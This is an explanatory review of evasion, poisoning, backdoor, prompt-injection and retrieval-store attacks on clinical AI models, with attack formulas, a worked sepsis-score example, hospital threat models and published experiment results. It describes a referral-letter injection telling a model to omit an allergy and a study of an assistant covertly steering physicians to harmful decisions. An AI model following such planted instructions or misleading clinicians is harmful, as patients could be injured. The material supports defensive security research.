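# Adversarial attacks and data poisoning against clinical AI models in use

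## Clinical AI models in use, and the two ways to attack them

Clinical AI models are programs trained on past medical data to read scans, heart tracings, laboratory values or written notes and produce outputs such as diagnoses, risk scores or draft letters. A deployed model is one in routine use, whose outputs reach clinicians, patients or the organisations that pay for care. Those outputs affect who gets treated and who gets paid, so some people have reasons to change them. They can do this in two main ways. An evasion attack alters an input so that an unchanged model gives the wrong output for it. A poisoning attack alters the training data, labels, feedback or updates from which a model learns, so that the model itself changes.

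Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, first focused on spam filters and later on image recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts the attacks by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. An early landmark in medicine was a *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, which PubMed indexes under fraud and insurance claim review. Attacks that only steal data, such as those that expose the people whose records trained a model, do not change the model's answers. 정종오 (2026), in *AI 학습 의료 데이터, 사이버 공격에 전방위 취약*, describes a *Nature* paper on the risk of such exposure.

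### One patient's path through a deployed model

Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray at a hospital that runs an AI model on such images. The technician who takes the X-ray and enters his details could swap or mislabel the image. The patient controls what he tells the staff. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that patients rarely have access to the model but do supply some of its data, particularly in telemedicine. A patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Outside clinics also supply data through the earlier scans and referral letters they send, and a clinic that wants its patient seen sooner has a motive to distort them.

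The image then goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where both the model and the radiologist retrieve it. An intruder who gets into the archive can alter or replace the image. Chang and colleagues note that many hospitals still run operating systems as old as Windows XP, whose weaknesses criminals know well. Intruders usually want money. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno imagines a future extortionist who corrupts a small share of the hospital's data without locking any of it, then offers to sell a list of what is still genuine. Staff might not notice the forgeries. In a study described in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, only 41% of the 17 radiologists spotted the synthetic images unprompted.

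The model often runs on a vendor's or cloud company's machines. These suppliers have deeper access than anyone else because they may control the training data, the weights and the software around them. Security researchers typically assume that such providers are what Chang and colleagues call "honest-but-curious", meaning that they might read data they should not but will run the model faithfully.

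The effect of a wrong output on the patient depends on the workflow. In the LungIMPACT trial at five NHS trusts in England, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that a radiologist could read them early. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, announced in March that reporting sped up but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. An attacker who could only switch off that flag would send our patient back to something like the ordinary queue, and a radiologist would still look at his X-ray. Patients have less protection where nobody checks the output. In a pilot that Utah launched in December 2025, an AI system checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals straight to a pharmacy without a doctor's involvement, Fortune (2026) reported.

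Even when a clinician makes the final decision, they may be less likely to stop a harmful one than one would hope. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for a series of neurocritical care cases. Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the assistant to steer them towards harmful choices in one condition and correct ones in the other. Physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted points with the aligned assistant and at 49% with the adversarial one. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under adversarial advice, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The researchers wrote the assistant's instructions, which few attackers could do, and a persuasive conversation has more influence than a number on a screen. The 49% figure therefore does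 not apply to a tampered X-ray score, but it weakens the common reply that the doctor will catch the error.

Clinicians can also be the attackers. They can usually query a model and choose its inputs without seeing its inner workings. Chang and colleagues give unnecessary treatment and billing fraud as possible motives. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but little access, so Chang and colleagues expect them to work through someone else.

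The decision, and later the true diagnosis, go into the health record, which staff and other software also write to. False entries can spread from the record to other services. According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, in the newsletter rationals, a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 after an AI tool summarising a hospital letter invented a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. A member of staff noticed problems in the draft but saved the uncorrected version by mistake. This was an accident, but a malicious entry could have spread the same way.

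Months or years later, those records may return to the model as training data. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) explain in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that a deployed model gets worse as equipment, patients and hospital protocols change. Its operators therefore compare its outputs with a sample that humans have labelled, and they retrain it on recent data when performance falls below a threshold or at regular intervals. If those records enter the training set, anyone who could alter the scan or the diagnosis along the way can also alter the next version of the model.

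Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators among those whose ordinary jobs give them this opportunity. Outsiders might also have it. The paper describes a scenario in which recruits would attend real appointments and give scripted medical histories, which an AI scribe (software that turns a consultation into a note) would then copy into the record. Karolinska Institutet (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, stresses that the scenario is hypothetical.

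### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Attack results mean little without one, since almost any AI model fails against an attacker who can do anything. NIST distinguishes three aims: disrupting a service, making its outputs serve the attacker, and extracting private information. Evasion serves the second aim, while poisoning can serve either of the first two, because the attacker may want to make the model useless or to cause one particular error.

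Attackers differ in their knowledge of the model as well as in their motives. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with no access to the real model can still build a deceptive input against a similar model of their own, and that input may also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. A vendor's engineer might have white-box access and a radiographer only black-box access, so they would face different problems in causing the same wrong diagnosis.

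In their hospital threat model, Abtahi and colleagues deliberately limit what the attacker can do. The attacker is an insider who knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses and can add data in the course of normal work, but has no access to the model's code, the training machines or the deployed system. Possible goals include sabotage, personal gain and harming a particular group of patients. For federated learning, in which hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a coordinator, they assume one compromised hospital among many honest ones. The compromised hospital can manipulate its own data or updates but cannot inspect the other hospitals' data.

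Lack of technical skill is also becoming less of a barrier to attackers. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a trained clinical risk model, a patient dataset and a written specification, and asked them to carry out four security tests, two of which were forms of evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. Newer models have since overtaken both. Because the agents already had the model and data, and the specification set out each algorithm in pseudocode, the experiment addressed the expertise an attack requires but did not test how an outsider would get in. As more people become able to carry out these attacks, it becomes more important for hospitals to control who can reach the model and its data.

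Researchers have studied some of these situations more than others. In the literature that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% of studies dealt with evasion and 41.1% with diagnosis from images, while only about 2% dealt with predicting disease risk. Hospitals use risk scores every day, but the few studies of them provide little evidence about whether they are safe.

### The two attacks as calculations

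A model uses numbers called weights, written w, to turn an input x into an output. The loss L(w, x, y) measures how wrong the output is when the true answer is y. It is close to zero for a confident correct output and grows as the output moves away from the truth. Training searches for weights that make the total loss over the training records small.

An evasion attacker leaves w alone and looks for a change d to one input:

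choose d to make L(w, x + d, y) as large as possible, while the size of d stays within a limit ε.

The change d is the perturbation. The limit ε keeps it small enough to escape notice, by capping how much each pixel in an image can change or by keeping a laboratory value within a range that a nurse would find believable. An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer makes the loss for that answer small instead. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how the loss responds to each part of the input and change every part in the direction that helps the attack. Without that access, the attacker has to query the model repeatedly or rely on transfer.

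A poisoning attacker does not need to touch the patient's input at all. They choose a set of false or altered training records, P, and leave the hospital or vendor to train in the normal way on the clean records C together with P:

w(P) = the weights that minimise the total loss over C and P;

choose P so that w(P) serves the attacker.

Data poisoning is one optimisation inside another, because the attacker has to anticipate how the training procedure will respond to the data. The attacker might want more errors everywhere, or errors for one patient or group. Some attackers, such as participants in federated learning or suppliers of ready-made models, can change the model's weights directly without altering the training data, which NIST calls model poisoning.

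### A sepsis score, attacked twice

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A hospital uses a model to estimate the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from two measurements. One is lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of very sick patients, in millimoles per litre. The other is heart rate in beats per minute. The model computes

z = 0.8 × (lactate − 2) + 0.05 × (heart rate − 90)

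and turns z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The ward gets an alert when p exceeds 0.5, which happens when z is above zero.

A patient with sepsis has a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 100. That gives z = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and p = 0.79, and the alert goes off.

Now suppose someone records a lactate of 1.2 and a heart rate of 92 instead. The score becomes z = −0.64 + 0.10 = −0.54, so p = 0.37, and no alert appears. The perturbation d is −1.8 for lactate and −8 for heart rate. A standard loss for a patient who really has sepsis is −ln p, which has risen from 0.24 to 1.00, as the definition of evasion requires. Lowering lactate by one unit changes z as much as lowering heart rate by 16 beats, so an attacker who knows the weights could have prevented the alert with a false lactate of 1.3 alone. Other patients still get correct scores, and a nurse can undo the attack by repeating the blood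 test and entering the true result.

For the poisoning version, leave this patient's values alone. Before the last retraining, someone slipped in old records in which patients with high lactate carried the answer "no sepsis". In response, training has cut the lactate weight from 0.8 to 0.1 and added an intercept, a constant term, of −0.7:

z = 0.1 × (lactate − 2) + 0.05 × (heart rate − 90) − 0.7.

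The true values, 3 and 100, now give z = −0.1 and p = 0.48. The ward gets no alert for this patient, or for any other patient with the same readings, for as long as the hospital uses these weights. The model also misses some sicker patients. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 95 used to score 0.86 and now scores 0.44. A well patient with a lactate of 1 and a heart rate of 80 scores 0.21 with both versions, and a septic patient with a heart rate of 110 still sets off the alert. If most of the patients in a routine check are healthy, the overall accuracy may look much as it did before. Repeating the blood test does not help, because the first result was correct.

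| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The patient's input, at capture, in storage or on its way to the model | Training records, labels, feedback, model updates or the weights |
| Timing | When the model is used | Before or during training, perhaps long before any harm |
| Patients affected | Usually one for each altered input | Every patient who fits the pattern the model has learned |
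| Persistence | Ends when staff correct the input | Lasts until someone replaces the model |
| Repair | Restore the true input and run the model again | Find the bad data, retrain or restore an older version, test it, and review past patients |

The table describes typical cases, but evasion could sometimes reach as many patients as poisoning does. For example, an intruder who controls the link between the picture archive and the model could alter every image that passes through it. That attack would still stop when the hospital closed the link, whereas poisoning can keep causing harm after the attacker has left the organisation. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, but they base this on expert judgement, and nobody has measured it in a hospital.

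Poisoning also requires someone else to train on the attacker's data, a practical weakness that accounts of the threat tend to overlook. If a vendor trained a model once, elsewhere, and then froze it, a dishonest technician at one hospital cannot poison it, but can still manipulate its inputs one patient at a time to produce wrong outputs.

An adversarial attack can also end up poisoning the training data. If the patient with the false lactate of 1.2 is later recorded as having sepsis, the archive will hold a septic patient with normal lactate. One such record makes no difference, but a few hundred in a small training set could teach the next version of the model that lactate matters less than it does. That is roughly the result the poisoner wanted, even if the people who falsified the readings only meant to silence some alerts.

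### Backdoors, prompt injection and poisoned document stores

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker first poisons the training data so that, for example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray goes with the answer "normal", and later adds that mark to the image of a patient whose disease they want the model to miss. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This makes them harder to carry out than ordinary poisoning, but they are also harder to find because the model works correctly on every test that lacks the trigger. The two-variable sepsis score is too simple to hide a backdoor, but an image model with millions of weights can hide one, and researchers have planted backdoors in several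 image models.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, such as a line in a referral letter telling it to leave out an allergy. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it is a kind of evasion by the definition above, although it stretches the idea of a small perturbation. The added text can be any length, provided that no clinician reads it. It can also affect later answers, because it stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

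A poisoned document store is harder to classify. Many clinical language models use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents, such as treatment guidelines, from a store when a clinician asks a question and use them to answer it. If someone plants a false guideline in the store, it changes the answer to every question that retrieves it, for every clinician, until somebody removes it. This resembles training-data poisoning in reach and persistence, but nobody has retrained the model, and the repair is much easier because deleting the document corrects later answers. In practice, these attacks can be classified by where the false material is, because that determines whether a hospital should clean the input, the document store or the model.

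### The public record of real attacks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of an attacker using evasion or poisoning to change the output of a clinical AI model in routine use. Most supposed incidents turn out not to be such attacks.

One web page describes such an attack. AI Security Wire's unsigned *Incident Report* claims that an intruder at an NHS trust in the east of England altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks, on their way from the archive to a screening model, so that the model would miss abnormal findings. It names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no other outlet seems to have reported the story. The technical account is also somewhat inconsistent. It says the attack produced confident negative results, but also that the vendor discovered the problem because scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. Unless the trust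 or a regulator confirms the incident, the report is best read as a fairly realistic scenario.

The nearest confirmed case did not involve a learned model. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made electronic health record software, admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from an opioid company in return for using the software to influence doctors' prescribing, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) explains that the kickbacks, nearly $1 million in total, paid for an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe the company's extended-release opioids. The alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs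 in kickback scheme*. The vendor built the alert itself, so it did not need an evasion or poisoning attack. Still, a company with full control of the software altered its advice for commercial gain, and that advice reached doctors for years through a system they used every day. The case is evidence against the common research assumption that suppliers will, at worst, try to learn private information.

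Researchers have also tested products that patients use. In early 2026 the security firm Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, and got it to triple a standard OxyContin dose, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances regardless of the conversation, that protocol checks govern the Utah renewals, and that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide. The test did not reach the Utah system or any patient's prescription, so it shows a weakness in the chatbot but not whether the later checks would stop such an attack. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes a flaw that the company's own staff found in a widely used AI scribe, and reports no attack by anyone else.

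Counting entries in AI incident lists will overstate how often attacks on clinical AI happen outside the laboratory, because some entries describe studies or demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, has an entry on a South Korean study of prompt injection. The attacks in that study succeeded in 94.4% of 216 conversations, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the patients were virtual. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, lists a chatbot demonstration as an incident, though it acknowledges that the demonstration involved no confirmed injury to a patient.

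Criminals' known attacks on hospitals are cruder. After a ransomware attack disrupted pathology services in London, one NHS trust estimated that, as of early January 2026, staff had been late in entering 161,560 pathology reports into patient records, The Record reported. The attackers did not manipulate a model, and did not need to, because a hospital without access to its blood results is already under pressure to pay.

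Few attacks may be on record partly because extortion and ordinary fraud already work and do not require anyone to understand a model. Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Eniolade writes that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, and a missed diagnosis caused by tampering looks the same in the notes as one caused by a poor model or a tired reader. Public reports cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

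## Altered medical images and signals

The evidence about evasion comes from experiments, mostly on images, because there is no well-documented attack on a hospital's model. In a typical experiment, researchers change every pixel of a scan too slightly for a doctor to notice, and the model's diagnosis flips.

### How tiny changes add up

A colour image 224 pixels on each side, a common input size for image models, contains 150,528 numbers because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and turns z into a probability as the sepsis model did. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, so no single pixel affects the score much.

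An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds only 0.001 × 0.02 to the score, but 150,528 of them add 3.0. This moves a patient's score from −1.5 (a probability of 0.18) to 1.5 (0.82). Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.008, nearly 400 times less, because about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel.

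Real image models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but most are built from parts that each behave like one. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the usual explanation for the weakness. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, favour another account, in which medical data contain statistical patterns that are meaningless to people but tend to accompany particular diagnoses. Nothing in training for accuracy alone discourages a model from using these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without changing anything a doctor would look at. The two accounts are compatible, since the first explains why a small change is enough and the second explains why a change designed for one model often fools another trained on similar data.

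### Gradient attacks and universal patches

An attacker with white-box access doesn't have to guess which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method calculates it in one step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y the true answer, w the model's weights and L the loss, as before. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the full limit ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the method were applied to the sepsis score of a patient who has sepsis, it would lower the input values for both lactate and heart rate.

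For a plain weighted sum, no attack within the limit can do better than this single step. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

x₀ = x;

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y))).

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. After each step, Clip brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. The result stays as close to the original as in the one-step method but usually fools the model more reliably.

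Both methods produce a perturbation for one particular image. A universal patch works on nearly any image. The attacker gives up on invisibility and designs a small picture, p, that they can paste on:

choose p to make the average of log P(target answer | image with p pasted on) as large as possible.

The average runs over many training images and over random positions, rotations and sizes of the patch, so p has to work in all of them. The patch is visible, which limits the attack to settings where nobody looks at the images. But the attacker no longer needs the patient's digital file. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks a patch on the camera lens so that another company's software classifies every eye as diseased. Image hashing, which compares a file with a fingerprint taken at capture, would not detect the patch, because it was already in the image when the fingerprint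 was taken.

### The first experiments on medical classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2018, and later work still builds on it. They trained three classifiers on public data, all using the standard network ResNet-50. One used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, one used chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, and one used close-up photographs of skin to detect melanoma. They then ran PGD for 20 steps with a limit of 0.02, always pushing the classifier towards the wrong answer. They also made ordinary patches from the real images that each model had classified most confidently, to compare with the adversarial patches. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

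| Input | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary image as patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50% on an even mix of cases. An accuracy of zero means that the attacker controlled every answer. The models gave these wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a hospital that checked for low confidence would not have caught them.

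The ordinary patches, used as a control, did less harm than the adversarial ones, so the adversarial patches did not work merely by covering part of the picture. But the ordinary patches did more harm than the accuracy figures suggest. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With an ordinary patch, the chest classifier's accuracy barely changed, but its AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, only slightly better than guessing.

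The black-box figures come from tests that favored the attacker, who developed the attack on their own model with the same architecture as the target and then transferred it. Finlayson and colleagues chose this setup because most successful medical image models of the time were adapted from a few well-known networks. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly has a harder task, and even with the right guess, the perturbation left more than a third of skin images correctly classified.

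### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line, and clinicians know what shapes that line can take. Ordinary PGD pushes each point on the line up or down by a fixed amount regardless of its neighbours, which leaves small square steps that no heart produces.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) used smoothing to make altered tracings harder to spot. They adjusted a signal with projected gradient descent (PGD), replaced each of its points with weighted averages of the points around it, and added the result to the tracing. They attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition to detect irregular rhythms from single-lead recordings, like those a smartwatch makes. The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis in 74% of the test recordings that the network had read correctly. Two specialists compared 250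 altered tracings with their originals and on average judged that 246.5 still showed the same rhythm. The specialists identified the altered tracing 95% of the time after ordinary PGD but only 62% of the time after the smoothed attack.

An attacker who alters a stored ECG can see the whole recording first, but one who tampers with a live monitor has to add a signal to heartbeats that have not happened yet. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) describes a short pulse designed to do this. The pulse had to work on any type of heartbeat and at any point within one, pass through the filters that remove electrical interference, and stay weak enough that the software would not count it as an extra beat. In simulation it succeeded up to 65.4% of the time. When the researchers built a signal generator and fed the pulse into real sensor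 readings, it worked three to five times in 40 attempts. Few papers on medical evasion attacks measure this drop between simulation and a working device, which was severe here. Still, a few false arrhythmias in two minutes of monitoring might be enough for someone who wants to bill for follow-up tests.

More recent work suggests that ECG attacks must be more visible to work on many patients. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) looked for a single perturbation that would work on every patient. Heartbeats vary so much between people that no universal attack succeeded within a limit of 10 microvolts, which is small enough to escape notice. Larger, smoother changes that imitate natural variation in the heartbeat achieved success rates of 82% on the model they were designed for and 58% on another network, compared with about 16% for an older method in transfer tests. Jia and Liao also propose using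 the forged tracings to train clinicians, which suggests that people could learn to recognise them.

### Lesions added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in a CT scan, which is a three-dimensional image. The software uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces forgeries, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other.

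The software finds a suitable spot in the lung and cuts out a small cube of the scan, 32 voxels on each side once rescaled. It blanks the middle of the cube, and a trained network fills the gap to match the surrounding anatomy. The network that adds cancer was trained on real nodules of 10 to 16 millimetres, while a second network, used to remove cancer, was trained on cubes that held only tiny benign nodules. The software then restores the original scale, adds noise to hide the smoothing, and pastes the cube back. This takes milliseconds, so malware could do it between the scan and the diagnosis without anyone directing it.

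The team mixed 70 tampered scans with 30 genuine ones and gave them to three radiologists who did not know that any had been altered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added, and judged 94% of those whose tumours had been erased from the scans to be healthy. A leading AI model for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

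A forged scan can deceive a radiologist as well as a model because the image itself is false. A PGD attack leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist who looks at the scan will see it and may wonder why the model did not detect it. After CT-GAN has removed the tumour, the radiologist and the model can both read the image correctly and still miss the disease. A second reader therefore protects much better against perturbations than against forgeries. The forger also needs to know nothing about the model, and the forged scan will still work if the hospital changes vendor. For the same reason, adversarial training, which makes a model resist perturbations, would not help. The hospital has to detect that the file was changed or scan the patient again.

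Some newer attacks use image generators to alter chest X-rays. *CoRPA* (2025) uses a text-to-image model, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses diffusion, the technique behind most current image generators. These changes can look more natural than pixel noise, but they make it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the generator has altered the visible signs of disease, a model that changes its answer may be correct about the new image. Researchers need a radiologist to confirm that the finding is still there before they count the new answer as an error.

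### Foundation models and vision-language models

Early attacks targeted classifiers built for one task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adapt it to several tasks. If many products share a foundation model that anyone can download, an attacker can study it privately.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) created a single faint pattern that works on almost any image of stained tissue. They adjusted the pattern to make the model's internal description of an altered image as different as possible from its description of the original, rather than to produce a particular wrong diagnosis. This spoils any task that relies on that description. Creating the pattern took 900 small tissue images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It cut the accuracy of its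 target model, UNI2-h, to 12%, roughly what guessing among nine tissue types would give. It also reduced the accuracy of models whose weights the attack never used, from 97% to 26% for Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% for Prov-GigaPath.

The attack was weaker on tissue from a different collection of cancers, where accuracy dropped by only about 20%. Wang and colleagues also tested perturbations made for individual images, which brought accuracy on those images to zero but left other images almost unaffected. As with heart tracings, perturbations that work across many images are weaker on each one. The task was to name the type of tissue in a small square, which is quite different from diagnosing a patient from a whole slide. The researchers argue that even proprietary products are at risk, but they tested seven public models and no products.

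Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are similarly vulnerable because they use image encoders that attackers can often obtain or imitate. In a case study of 100 chest X-rays in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), imperceptible changes led general-purpose models to make confident misdiagnoses. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) designed software called MedFocusLeak to avoid altering the diagnostically important part of the image. It outlines that region and changes only patches of background, by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. It uses four public encoders to design the changes, which are intended to draw the model's attention from the disease to the altered background, and then submits the image to models whose internals it cannot access.

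MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 on the open model InternVL and a little under 0.5 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Another language model assigned these scores based on how well the attack changed the clinical findings while keeping the answer plausible, so they are not the share of patients misdiagnosed. They are more useful for comparing results. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.74 as the limit on changes to the image rose from 4 to 16 brightness levels, while the images became less like the originals.

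An altered image can also mislead retrieval-augmented generation when the system uses the patient's scan to search its document store. *Medusa* (2025) perturbs the scan so that the search returns the wrong documents. In a test on pneumonia reports, with each pixel changed by at most 8 brightness levels, the attack succeeded 63% of the time against the medical search model MONET and 66% against BiomedCLIP, compared with 2% and 27% for an earlier transfer method.

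### Attacks on image tokenizers

Some newer systems put an image tokenizer in front of the model. The tokenizer turns a scan into a sequence of codes, or tokens, from a fixed list. An encoder computes a set of numbers for each part of the image, and the tokenizer replaces each set with the nearest entry on the list. The system can then classify the codes directly, turn them back into an image for an ordinary classifier, or pass them to a model that answers questions.

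Loughzali, Reki and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested attacks on four tokenizers, which convert images into codes, using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. The damage depended on whether a classifier read the codes directly or used images rebuilt from them. One attack used the correct diagnosis and the classifier's gradients. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, it cut the AUC on rebuilt images to 0.013 or less for every tokenizer, while direct classification kept an AUC of at least 0.74. A second attack used only the tokenizer's public weights and did roughly the opposite. Its worst effect was on MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, whose AUC for direct classification fell from 0.919 to 0.239 while its rebuilt images remained usable. A developer who tested only one of these methods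 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the tokenizer was safe.

Changing the codes did little harm by itself. In a control experiment, the attacker altered each part of the image just enough to change its code. Nearly all the codes changed, but the diagnoses mostly didn't, presumably because each new code meant almost the same as the old one. The harmful attack continued past that point and moved the model's internal description of the image about twice as far.

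The same attack also worked on a version of LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, that used MedITok to read images. At 8/255, only 1% of the model's answers remained correct, against 98% in the control. The model described advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. The attacker had not seen the question or the language model's weights. The tests used only 20 images from each of the three collections, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but effects this large are unlikely to be chance. The paper describes LLaVA-Med as a deployed model, but the tests used a downloaded copy, not a system in use at a hospital.

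MedITok was the most accurate tokenizer on clean images and the most fragile under attack. It lost 0.680 of its AUC under the second attack, while UniTok, which has the same architecture but was trained on general images, lost 0.186. This counts against the assumption that a specialist model will be safer, but it doesn't prove that medical training causes fragility, because other differences in training may have contributed.

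### Ordinary noise is a different test

Scans are often blurred, grainy or badly exposed, and developers test models on such images. These tests measure average performance over ordinary disturbances, whereas an attacker searches for the one that does the most damage, so a model can pass them and still fail completely under attack. When Wang and colleagues replaced their attack pattern with random noise of the same maximum size, accuracy hardly changed on any of the seven models. Loughzali and colleagues found the same with LLaVA-Med, where random noise changed 75% of the codes and did no harm.

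Ordinary image disturbances can also seriously impair a model's performance. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 40 kinds, including motion blur, metal streaks in CT and uneven staining of tissue. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about medical images fell from 67% to about 31%, while three medical models lost less than a fifth of their accuracy. MedGemma, the steadiest of the three on questions, dropped from 65% to 22% on marking where a finding was. These results help a hospital with an old scanner choose a model, but they don't show which model would best withstand an attack.

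Loughzali and colleagues suggest that compression or transmission faults could accidentally produce the same harmful perturbations as a deliberate attack. Their random-noise result makes this look unlikely, but real faults have more structure than random noise, and nobody seems to have tested the claim directly.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, found that adding a little random noise to an attacked image usually restored its original diagnosis and barely affected clean images. But when Han and colleagues added noise to their altered ECGs and smoothed the result, 87.6% of them still fooled the network. The noise was about three times as strong as the attack in the image study but weaker than the attack's limit in the ECG study, which may explain much of the difference.

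### Access inside a hospital's imaging network

In most of these experiments, the attacker can already alter the image. In a hospital, an attacker would have to gain access to it after it is captured and before the model processes it.

Mirsky and colleagues showed that intercepting hospital scans can be easy. With one hospital's permission, they waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, between a CT scanner and the network. Installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device from a waiting room about 20 metres away. A test scan of a medical dummy crossed the network in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes, they also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. They tested only one hospital, several years ago, but learned that hospitals commonly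 leave internal scan traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment cannot handle encryption.

Attackers can reach some imaging systems over the internet. In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched for online services that use DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). After discarding decoys and false signals, which made up 39% of the apparent total, they found 3,979 services that used no encryption and accepted connections without a login. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an intruder could exploit remotely. DICOM includes a command for storing files, so an intruder might be able to add a forged scan.

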